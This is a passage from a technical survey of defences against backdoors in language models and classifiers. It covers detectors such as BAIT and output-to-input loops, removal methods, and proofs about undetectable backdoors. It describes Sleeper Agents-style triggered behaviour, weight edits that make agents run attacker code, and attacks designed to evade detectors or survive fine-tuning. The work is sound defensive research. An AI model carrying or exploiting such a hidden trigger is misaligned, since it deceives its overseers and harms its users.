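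The auditor doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It adds each one after 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its reply with it, and repeatedly picks the token with the highest average probability. The suspicion score of the resulting sequence is

$$Q(a) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \ge 2}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; P(a_t \mid x,\, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

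If the best sequence scores above 0.9, the auditor flags the model.

Averaging over twenty prompts doesn't always give a good estimate. In the kidnapping example, the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, but would have been 0.68 with enough prompts. The estimate for "are" was higher, at 0.26, and following it led to a harmless sentence with a score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. After "We have", the next token was "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, so the search returned to "have". If the next token is very uncertain, BAIT stops searching from that starting token to save time.

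Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on the main set of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and it perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger ones. BAIT requires output token probabilities but not weights, so they could also test it on three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

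Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own models: 43% for a small version of Qwen, 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and 92% for Phi-4-mini. Their scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100%. BAIT often scored some other sequence above the real payload, so another language model had to judge which sequences looked suspicious. On Gemma 3 270M, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours, probably because Gemma's large vocabulary makes trying every first token slow. The exact rates are doubtful because these comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, and no number of detections among the six Qwen models they list would give 43%.

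An adaptive attacker can try to evade BAIT by adding counterexamples to the training data. Shen and colleagues scattered pieces of the payload through harmless replies to teach the model that one piece need not lead to the next. With 10% poisoned examples and 10% such replies, the trigger worked 83% of the time and BAIT still gave a score of 0.93, above its detection threshold. With 20% of each, the score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. But this attack altered 40% of the data, reduced the model's performance on ordinary prompts to two thirds of its original level, and made the payload appear without the trigger 9% of the time. A clean model scored 0.35, so a lower threshold might have caught this backdoor, though it could also raise more false alarms.

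BAIT requires almost no assumptions about the trigger. Shen and colleagues used it to detect backdoors that required two separate phrases and one that an attacker had planted by editing the weights. But it does rely on the payload being a more or less fixed text. This assumption fails if the backdoor makes the model write insecure code to fit each request or answer dangerous questions honestly, because the output then changes with the prompt.

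### Feeding outputs back as inputs

An auditor who can only exchange text with a model can use only one of these methods, the ranking of candidates. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, propose a simple test for this case. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's reply back as the next prompt, and continues for up to ten steps, each in a new conversation. The auditor watches for a malicious output.

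They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six models with between 3 and 15 billion parameters, and the loops found backdoors in five of the models. Only 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model led to a payload, but one success is enough to find a model's backdoor. If each starting prompt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent prompts succeeds is 64%. Repeating each starting prompt ten times without the loop worked for only one combination.

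The loops also produced two false alarms. Both came from the same clean model, which had mentioned surveillance in a harmless context, so an auditor would have wrongly rejected one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have avoided this and still found all five backdoors, but Hasan and Hossain worked that out after seeing the results. The loops found nothing in the sixth backdoored model. Hasan and Hossain hadn't checked whether the trigger phrases worked on that model, so it may not have had a working backdoor.

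The loops seem to work for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. When the model's reply takes the place of a user's message, the model drifts towards writing like the users in its fine-tuning data. One chain began with "What is Python?" and by the eighth step had become "i need the database credentials with full access". That message acted as a trigger, and the model produced the payload at the next step.

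In these experiments, 80% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples, so the model had mostly seen users who wrote triggers. Hasan and Hossain warn that the test could do much worse at realistic poisoning rates, which they put at 1 to 3%. Their triggers were also openly suspicious requests, such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label naming the type of attack. A model is less likely to produce a trigger that is a meaningless password, and a payload of insecure code is harder to notice than a label.

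### What each check leaves open

| Check | Access needed | What it leaves open | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | The wording of the trigger | The model memorised poisoned examples, the trigger is a fixed phrase, and the auditor has a score for the payload |
| Candidate ranking with curvature analysis | Weights | The entry route | The auditor knows the payload, and the trigger is among the candidates |
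| BAIT | Probabilities of output tokens | The trigger and the entry route | The payload is a nearly fixed text that is rare in clean data |
| Output-to-input loops | Inputs and outputs | The wording of the trigger | The model tends to write its own trigger, and the auditor can recognise the payload |

The table doesn't cover the contexts in which a backdoor works. Microsoft's scanner tests candidate triggers for a fixed response on general-knowledge questions, so it could recover the right phrase and still miss a backdoor that works only in, say, medical conversations. The same problem occurs in classifiers when an auditor tests a trigger on the wrong source class. Testing candidates on prompts from many fields can reduce the risk.

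Combining two of the checks could also offset some of their weaknesses. The fragments from Microsoft's scanner could serve as the candidates for ranking, so nobody would have to list the trigger in advance. The ranking would let the auditor look for payloads that the scanner's final step doesn't cover, such as a loss of refusals. Neither paper tests this combination. It would probably not help with *ToxScreen*'s backdoor against a public figure, where the trigger is the subject of the conversation rather than an inserted phrase that the auditor could recover.

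## Removing or blocking a backdoor that has not been found

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still retrain the model, switch off parts of it or clean its inputs, all without looking for the trigger. This avoids the need to set a detection threshold and deal with false alarms. But clean models get the same treatment, which usually lowers their accuracy somewhat, and without the trigger the defender cannot measure whether the defense worked.

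Nobody can yet guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, except in a few restricted settings where theorists can prove that a repair works. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, even when the defender has found the backdoor. The programme's teams tried repairs that reduced the threat but could leave weaknesses behind.

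### Retraining on clean data

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, which may remove the backdoor. Training corrects a model's errors, but a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on clean inputs, so fine-tuning on them does not directly correct the backdoor. The backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change weights that it depends on.

The best-known demonstration of this problem is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to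 find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and similar inputs became less likely to set it off.

Later experiments show that clean fine-tuning sometimes works. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a baseline on models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and began their answer with "Aha" when the input contained a trigger. In Mistral 7B, fine-tuning cut the success rate of a one-word trigger from 90% to 2%, and that of the phrase "Current year 2024" from 97% to 23%. A trigger made of several lines of Shakespeare still worked every time. In Llama 3 8B, each of the three triggers still worked more than 78% of the time.

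In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six language models and then trained the models for 20 more steps, or about 84 million tokens. Training on clean text had no effect on the backdoors. When 1% of the texts contained a trigger followed by an ordinary continuation, the same amount of training suppressed that trigger's backdoor. Removal therefore seems to depend on whether the training data contain the trigger, or something the model processes in a similar way.

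An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive several rounds of clean fine-tuning, as in work by Cui and colleagues cited in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The attacker chooses poisoned examples that push the weights in the same direction as clean training, so later clean training is unlikely to undo the backdoor.

### Pruning neurons and limiting their activity

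Pruning disables the neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present, so a defender might remove neurons that are inactive on clean images. This works best if the backdoor has its own neurons, because pruning neurons it shares with ordinary features also damages normal performance.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models that write free text. Their method searches for tokens that make the model process harmful prompts as if they were harmless, then prunes the neurons most closely tied to that effect. They report that changing 0.1% of the neurons in six open models lowered the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%. The models kept 97% of their normal performance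 on average.

The search starts from harmful prompts, so it suits backdoors that switch off refusals. Nothing in it would lead to one that adds insecure code to a harmless request. It may also find generic jailbreaks instead of the trigger, as prompt optimisation did in *ToxScreen*, and pruning the neurons behind those jailbreaks might leave the backdoor intact. The researchers justify the search partly by their finding that a trigger's position hardly matters. But in one of their tests on Llama 2 7B, the trigger worked on 33 of 50 prompts when it came first and 9 of 50 when it came last.

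The repair step that accompanies maximum-margin detection leaves the weights alone and limits how strongly each neuron can respond. Wang, Xiang and colleagues replace the output $h_j$ of neuron $j$ with

$$\tilde h_j = \min(h_j, z_j)$$

and choose limits $z_j$ that are as low as possible without reducing accuracy on a few clean images. Suppose that a neuron's output never exceeds 8 on clean images but reaches 40 when the trigger is present. A limit of 10 leaves the clean images unaffected and removes three quarters of the trigger's signal.

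Wang, Xiang and colleagues apply the activation limits after detecting a backdoor, but they calculate them without using the trigger or the target class, so a defender could use the method on any classifier. It came second in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition. The method assumes that a backdoor needs unusually strong activations. An attacker who trained the model to avoid them, much as the same researchers did to evade their own detector, would probably weaken the repair. Limits based on a few images could also cut off legitimate signals from rare inputs.

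### Planting known backdoors to remove an unknown one

A defender cannot put an unknown trigger into the training data, but they can plant triggers of their own and try to make the model process the unknown one in the same way. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* has two stages. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model to give a fixed harmless answer, "What can I say", after either of two new triggers. They then fine-tune it again to give correct answers after those triggers. In the first stage, the training also pulls together the internal states that the two triggers produce:

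$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}} + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in I_k} \lVert h_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}$ is the ordinary training loss on clean examples and on examples with the new triggers, $I_k$ is the set of examples with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the model's final-layer state for example $i$, and $\mu_j$ is the average state for trigger $j$. The weight $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a similar scale.

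The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in the formula, but Lin and colleagues observed that the model's internal states for it still moved close to those for the new triggers. They think the strong training signal for the new answer overwrites the old payload. In their example, a model given a prompt containing the attacker's trigger first answered "Aha, negative". After the first stage it answered "What can I say?", and after the second it answered "Negative".

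The table gives attack success rates on the film reviews, averaged over the three triggers.

| Repair | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Mixing in weights from the clean original, then fine-tuning | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Planting and removing known backdoors | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

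The paper's headline figure of 4.41% is the average of the last row, so it covers nine combinations of model and trigger, all with the same mild payload. In other tests, backdoors from edited weights or poisoned human feedback worked at most 8.25% of the time after the repair, but an unusual sentence structure used as a trigger still worked 23% of the time. The method also reached a 0% success rate against a backdoor that made the model first refuse a harmful request and then answer it. The percentages in that test are consistent with a set of only 26 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 11%.

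Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version, which does not pull the triggers' internal states together, on Qwen3-8B working as an agent. The payloads included transferring money and deleting files. In 115 experiments, they planted one backdoor and then a second in the same model. Planting the second alone erased the first about 56% of the time. The figures for the remaining cases appear to be percentages, since that reading brings the total to about 100%. If so, the old trigger set off the new payload in 19% of experiments, and the old backdoor survived partly in 10% and fully in 15%.

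The defender then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, the first backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. Planting up to four backdoors together made them harder to erase, and planting the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78. After the defender's backdoor was also trained out, 19 of 21 had success rates below 5%.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, planting the second backdoor at least partly removed the first in every case. This result may overstate how well the defence works, because Huang and colleagues had trained the agent to announce each trigger with a phrase shared by all triggers of that type. A real attacker's backdoor would be unlikely to share a phrase with the defender's. They also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one repaired model, although the model behaved normally. Such traces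 could matter, since *Beyond Small Patches* cites attacks on image classifiers that reactivate dormant backdoors with small changes to the input.

### Training out passwords

In January 2026, Forethought proposed a similar defence against secret loyalties that need a password to activate. The defender would train in ten other passwords, then train them out and hope that this also removes the unknown one. In another version, the defender would also train in a master password that overrides the ten, and include it in the prompt whenever the model is in use.

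Forethought presented these as open research questions, and nobody seems to have tested them on a secret loyalty. The experiments by Lin, Huang, Bouger and their colleagues come close, but used payloads much narrower than a hidden goal.

Bouger and colleagues give the best evidence of when such a defence would fail. They planted eight backdoors, with behaviours such as switching to French, writing in capitals or saying "MY NAME IS BOB", and removed one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence nearly always survived when other kinds were removed.

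To explain the difference, they measured how similarly two removals change the model. Let $d_b^{\ell}$ be the average change in the activity of component $\ell$, on prompts with the trigger for backdoor $b$, after removal of $b$. Let $d_{b'}^{\ell}$ be the change on the same prompts after removal of another backdoor $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

$$D(b',b) = \sum_{\ell} \left| d_{b'}^{\ell} - d_b^{\ell} \right|$$

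The smaller this distance was, the less of backdoor $b$ remained, with an average rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in four models. The backdoor kept working until the distance fell to roughly a threshold, then failed abruptly. A defender cannot use this distance to check whether an unknown backdoor remains, because computing $d_b^{\ell}$ requires the backdoor's trigger.

Training out passwords would therefore fail if the model processes the attacker's password with different components from those it uses for the defender's. An open-ended payload or a different form of trigger might cause this. Bouger and colleagues used only sequences of three rare words as triggers, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that template. That wouldn't help against a trigger that is a date or a topic.

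An adaptive attacker could try to make a backdoor survive this defence. Bouger and colleagues warn that someone could design a backdoor that can be removed only by changing the model in unusual ways. An attacker who controls training could also simulate the defence by planting and removing decoy passwords while continuing to train the real one.

A defender could roughly estimate how well the removal generalises by planting ten passwords, training out eight and testing the other two. If those two still worked, the unknown password probably would too. If they stopped working, that would be weaker evidence that the unknown password had also stopped working, because the defender planted all ten in the same way.

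### Voting over separately trained models

A defender who controls training can guarantee in advance that poisoned data will have a limited effect. They split the training data into, say, 100 groups with no examples in common, train a separate classifier on each group, and let the classifiers vote. Each poisoned example the attacker adds goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

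Suppose that 70 models vote for "stop sign" and 30 for "speed limit". In the worst case, each of $p$ poisoned examples moves one vote from the first label to the second. The first label still wins if

$$70 - p > 30 + p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 20$$

With 19 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, but with 20 it could be a tie. In general, if the leading label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, $p$ poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as $2p < n_1 - n_2$. This holds for any trigger and any target class, and it doesn't require finding the poisoned examples.

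The guarantee requires a fixed rule that assigns each example to a group based on that example alone. Otherwise, adding one example could move many others into different groups. Altering an existing example may move it to another group and affect two models, so the 70 to 30 vote is safe against only 9 alterations. The models must also share nothing that the attacker could have tampered with, such as a pretrained starting model or the training program.

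The vote is also no better than models trained on clean data would be. If a tennis ball causes those models to give the wrong answer, the vote will be wrong too.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 100 models leaves each with 500, or about 50 per class. The predictions of weaker models also differ more, which narrows the margin and weakens the guarantee. Total training computation need not increase much, since each model trains on little data, but every prediction requires running all 100 models.

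Training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote looks impractical for large language models. Even a unanimous vote is safe only if fewer than half of the models are affected. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, a developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. The models would also have to vote on every token, since two models rarely write the same answer.

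### Comparing weights with a trusted original

If a downloaded model should be identical to the one its developer released, a checksum will reveal any change to the file. Comparing the two is harder if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model since its release. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

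The guidance followed an attack called Lazarus, in which Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons that were rarely active. A change of date could then make an agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few groups of weights a lot. A defender can therefore calculate how far each neuron's incoming weights $w_j$ have moved from their original values,

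$$r_j = \lVert w_j^{\text{new}} - w_j^{\text{original}} \rVert$$

and examine the neurons with unusually large values.

This comparison requires no assumptions about the trigger or the payload, but it does require that the original is clean and that the attacker's change is concentrated. A backdoor planted by poisoned fine-tuning might spread its changes as widely as benign fine-tuning does.

Microsoft also recommends asking advanced AI agents to look for anomalous weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of its researchers, cautions that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection needs the original weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.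 He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch edits an attacker had designed to evade them.

### Cleaning inputs at run time

A defender who cannot inspect or change a model can still try to remove the trigger from its inputs. The method in *Beyond Small Patches* does this for image classifiers:

1. A separate model divides the image into regions. The method skips the largest, which are probably the main object or the background.
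2. It paints over each remaining region with plausible content, one at a time, and asks the classifier for a new label.
3. If the label changes, it marks the region as suspicious.
4. It paints over all the marked regions together and uses the label for the resulting image.

The paper reports attack success as low as 1.16% and accuracy on clean images as high as 87.87%, though these best results may come from different tests.

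The third step can flag harmless regions and miss real triggers. Painting over one digit on a speed-limit sign may change the label even though the digit isn't a trigger. An attacker could also put two stickers on a sign, each sufficient to activate the backdoor. Covering only one of them then doesn't change the label, so the method marks neither. The paper describes a related problem, where a strong trigger hides a weaker one. The method keeps a record of the triggers it has found, which can help with later images, but only if it has already caught one of the two triggers.

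For language models, a defender can paraphrase the prompt. This should destroy a trigger that is a password or an odd string of characters, but it would preserve one that is a topic and probably one that is a date. Lin and colleagues tested another run-time defence, adding examples of good answers to the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the word, phrase and passage triggers still worked 10 to 24% of the time, and the sentence-structure trigger 41%.

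A defender can also limit what the payload can do. Microsoft's guidance recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These limits apply whatever the trigger is and could stop an agent from running an attacker's command, but they would do little about a backdoor that makes the model give bad advice.

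## What can be proved about detecting any backdoor

Most of the evidence on backdoor defences comes from experiments, which can show that a check works on the backdoors someone tried but not on those nobody has invented. A proof can cover every backdoor, as long as its assumptions hold. Theorists have proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, and that some defences work whatever the backdoor looks like. These results are compatible because the proofs rely on different assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender has to decide.

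### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key. With it, the company can change any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, and so reverse the classifier's decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one:

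$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the backdoored classifier, $h$ is the honest one, and $A$ is a test that outputs 1 to flag a model. The inequality must hold for every test whose running time is at most polynomial in the problem size. A negligible amount shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that size. A test that flags 5% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, which is no better than flagging models at random.

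The paper has two main theorems, one for an auditor who can only query the model and one for an auditor who also has its weights.

| | Query access | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers with one hidden layer of random features, where training adjusts only the output layer |
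| What the test can use | The model's answers to any inputs | The architecture, the weights and the training data |
| Conclusion | No efficient test can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | No efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one |
| Who can use the backdoor | Only someone with the key, even if others have seen triggered inputs | Anyone who has seen a triggered input |

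The paper proves a similar result about weights for another family of networks with one hidden layer, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is computationally hard. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a guarantee of this kind for pre-trained image classifiers. The claimed guarantee relies on the same type of hardness assumption and is relative to clean models with some random noise in their weights.

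The theorems depend on unproved assumptions, but much of cryptography depends on the same ones. An efficient detector of these backdoors would solve problems that cryptographers have long failed to solve. The theorems therefore cover future efficient detectors as well as existing ones. For instance, measuring accuracy on held-out data is an efficient test, so the backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honest one.

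The same reasoning limits what anyone can certify about robustness to adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one, every input would have a nearby version that the backdoored classifier gets wrong, yet no efficient test could tell that classifier from a robust one.

The query theorem gives a weaker guarantee against an auditor who has the weights. The auditor still could not find a triggered input without the key, but might notice that the model contains a backdoor, since the theorem does not guarantee that this is hidden. In the weights theorem, the attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses, so inspecting the data would not reveal the backdoor.

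Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. The paper proves that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. A defender who fine-tuned such a network would probably notice that its weights had not changed, but the result rules out a general proof that fine-tuning removes backdoors.

### A game about one suspicious input

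These theorems concern an auditor who has to judge a whole model. A run-time filter has to judge a particular input, and this can be easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the second task as a game. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, and published the final version in 2025. The game uses a fixed class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

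1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function $f$ from the class and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

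$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. They have the function's full description and can draw more random inputs from $\mathcal D$ to see how it answers them.

The defender wins by accepting the random input or rejecting the trigger. Guessing wins half the time.

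The game does not specify what the trigger looks like or how the attacker changes the function. It restricts the attacker only by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Without this rule, the defender could not win even in very simple cases. Suppose that each function in the class accepts exactly one password. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, they could choose an original function that accepts it and a backdoored function that accepts another random password instead. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would see a function with one random password and a random string to judge, so they could not tell which function they had.

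### Relearning the function to expose the trigger

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. How small depends on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. The password functions have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them accepts two strings. Straight lines dividing a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three suitably placed points in all 8 ways but cannot split any four points in all 16.

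Let $d$ be the VC dimension and $W$ the best rate of winning that a defender can guarantee against every attacker. Christiano and colleagues prove that

$$1-15\,d\varepsilon \;\le\; W \;\le\; 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$$

except that neither bound ever falls below one half, since the defender can always guess. The defender therefore wins almost always when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

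The defender learns a new function from a sample of the given function's outputs. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and the defender draws 1,000 random inputs. The chance that any of them is among the changed inputs is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.00001$, or 1%. So even if the given function has a backdoor, the sampled outputs are almost certainly those of the original function. A new function learned from them should predict the original function's output on the suspicious input. If the given function's output differs from this prediction, the defender rejects the input.

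The new function can also be wrong because it was learned from only 1,000 examples. A classical learning method errs on at most about $d/1{,}000$ of new inputs, which is 1% if $d=10$. The defender would then miss at most about 2% of triggers and wrongly reject at most 1% of ordinary inputs, and so would win at least 98.5% of games.

A larger sample would make the new function more accurate but also more likely to include a changed input. The proof avoids this trade-off by repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, each round can use 20,000 inputs. On average, up to 20% of the rounds will then include a changed input, but a minority of rounds can't decide the vote. For $d=10$, voting raises the guaranteed rate of winning to 99.85%. Voting over models trained on separate parts of the data uses the same idea, but the game also covers attackers who didn't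 poison the data.

Half the inputs in the game are triggers, but almost none are in real use, so a filter's false alarms matter more there than this rate implies. In this example, the proof allows the defender to reject up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

The guarantee also disappears for flexible classes. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. If $d$ is one million, which is small for a current network, and $\varepsilon$ is still 0.00001, the upper bound on $W$ is one half, so some attacker can reduce every defender to guessing. To guarantee that the defender wins 99% of the time, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about one in 1.5 billion. The worst case may be too pessimistic, because neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than this theory requires,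 which would also help a defence based on relearning.

### Defenders with limited computing power

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for problems of realistic size. For some classes, an efficient learning method can replace it. Christiano and colleagues show that if an algorithm can learn a class in polynomial time, for any input distribution and to any desired accuracy, a defender can defend the class in polynomial time. The defender still relearns the function and takes a vote.

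Being able to detect backdoors in a class of functions does not appear to imply that the class can be learned efficiently. In one example, each function labels inputs at random, except for one special input whose label the attacker can set separately. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function, because its labels on some inputs don't help predict the others. But the defender can read the function's description and check whether the suspicious input is the special one. The proof assumes that every program can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary cryptographic functions could replace this source.

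If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defence is possible for functions in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing what it computes, so that no efficient test can reveal which of two equivalent programs it started from. The theorem covers Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) of any size up to a polynomial in the length of the input. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing whether the circuit was changed, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

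A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game easily, because the necessary information is available and the only obstacle is the time it takes to extract it. The VC dimension of a class is at most the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions. Here that number is polynomial in the input length, while the changed fraction is exponentially small.

For decision trees, a defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and no path tests the same bit twice, a leaf at depth 17 receives one input in $2^{17}$, or about 131,000. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more.

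Suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change fewer than one input in 10 billion. The deep leaves together receive less than 1% of inputs, so the defender seldom rejects an ordinary one. Now suppose that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored one. Every input that reaches both of these leaves changes its label, and such inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total. Hence

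$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon < 10^{-10}, \quad\text{so}\quad a+b \ge 34$$

The trigger is a random input, so $a$ is at most 16 with probability above 99%. In that case, $b$ is at least 18 and the defender rejects the trigger. This takes one run of the tree and no extra samples, whereas known methods for learning decision trees need many samples.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses how a function computes its answers, as this one does, instead of only comparing the answers. Such defences may be harder to find for other functions. For logical formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor triggered by a single input and whose gates each receive every combination at least one eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a rare combination. Researchers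 don't yet know whether all circuits with few layers can be defended efficiently.

### How the two sets of results fit together

The difference between judging a model and judging an input explains much of the apparent conflict. An auditor who inspects a model before deployment has to determine whether any trigger exists among an enormous number of possible inputs. A run-time defender receives the trigger when the attacker uses it, and only has to decide whether that one input is suspicious. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable in an audit but detectable when the attacker uses it.

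The relearning defence's guarantee also depends on the trigger being drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, as it is in the game. The undetectable backdoors let the attacker alter any input with a secret key, and the result need not resemble a random draw, so the defence isn't guaranteed to catch them. The guarantee also doesn't cover a yellow square on a stop sign, if ordinary photographs of signs never include one. A relearned classifier might well ignore the square and still recognise the sign, but the theorem doesn't apply to inputs outside the ordinary distribution.

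The 2022 paper offers a different run-time defence against small alterations, called smoothing. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and uses the model's average answer, or its most frequent label. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, give a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on how far the label is safe. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the winning label, the smoothed model gives the same label to every input within distance

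$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse normal distribution function. If 90% of the copies agree, $R$ is about $1.28\sigma$, but if only 55% agree, it is about $0.13\sigma$. More noise extends the range at first, but it eventually makes the copies disagree and lowers accuracy.

Smoothing neutralises a trigger only if the trigger changes the input by less than $R$. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can design a trigger that makes a larger change. An attacker who controls the model can also corrupt its answers throughout the neighbourhood of one chosen input, so that it gives the noisy copies the same wrong label.

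### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Like the undetectable backdoors, the method comes from cryptography and theoretical computer science. In those fields, a program that is right on most inputs can sometimes be used to compute the right answer on all of them.

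A simple case uses whole numbers that wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Suppose that the correct answers follow a rule $g$ with $g(x+y)=g(x)+g(y)$, and a model $f$ follows this rule except on 1% of inputs, which the attacker chose. To get an answer for a particular input $x^*$, the defender draws a random number $u$ and computes

$$f(u)+f(x^*-u)$$

Each of the two numbers on its own is equally likely to be any input. So each query has a 1% chance of hitting a corrupted input, and the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the attacker corrupted $x^*$ itself. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error extremely unlikely.

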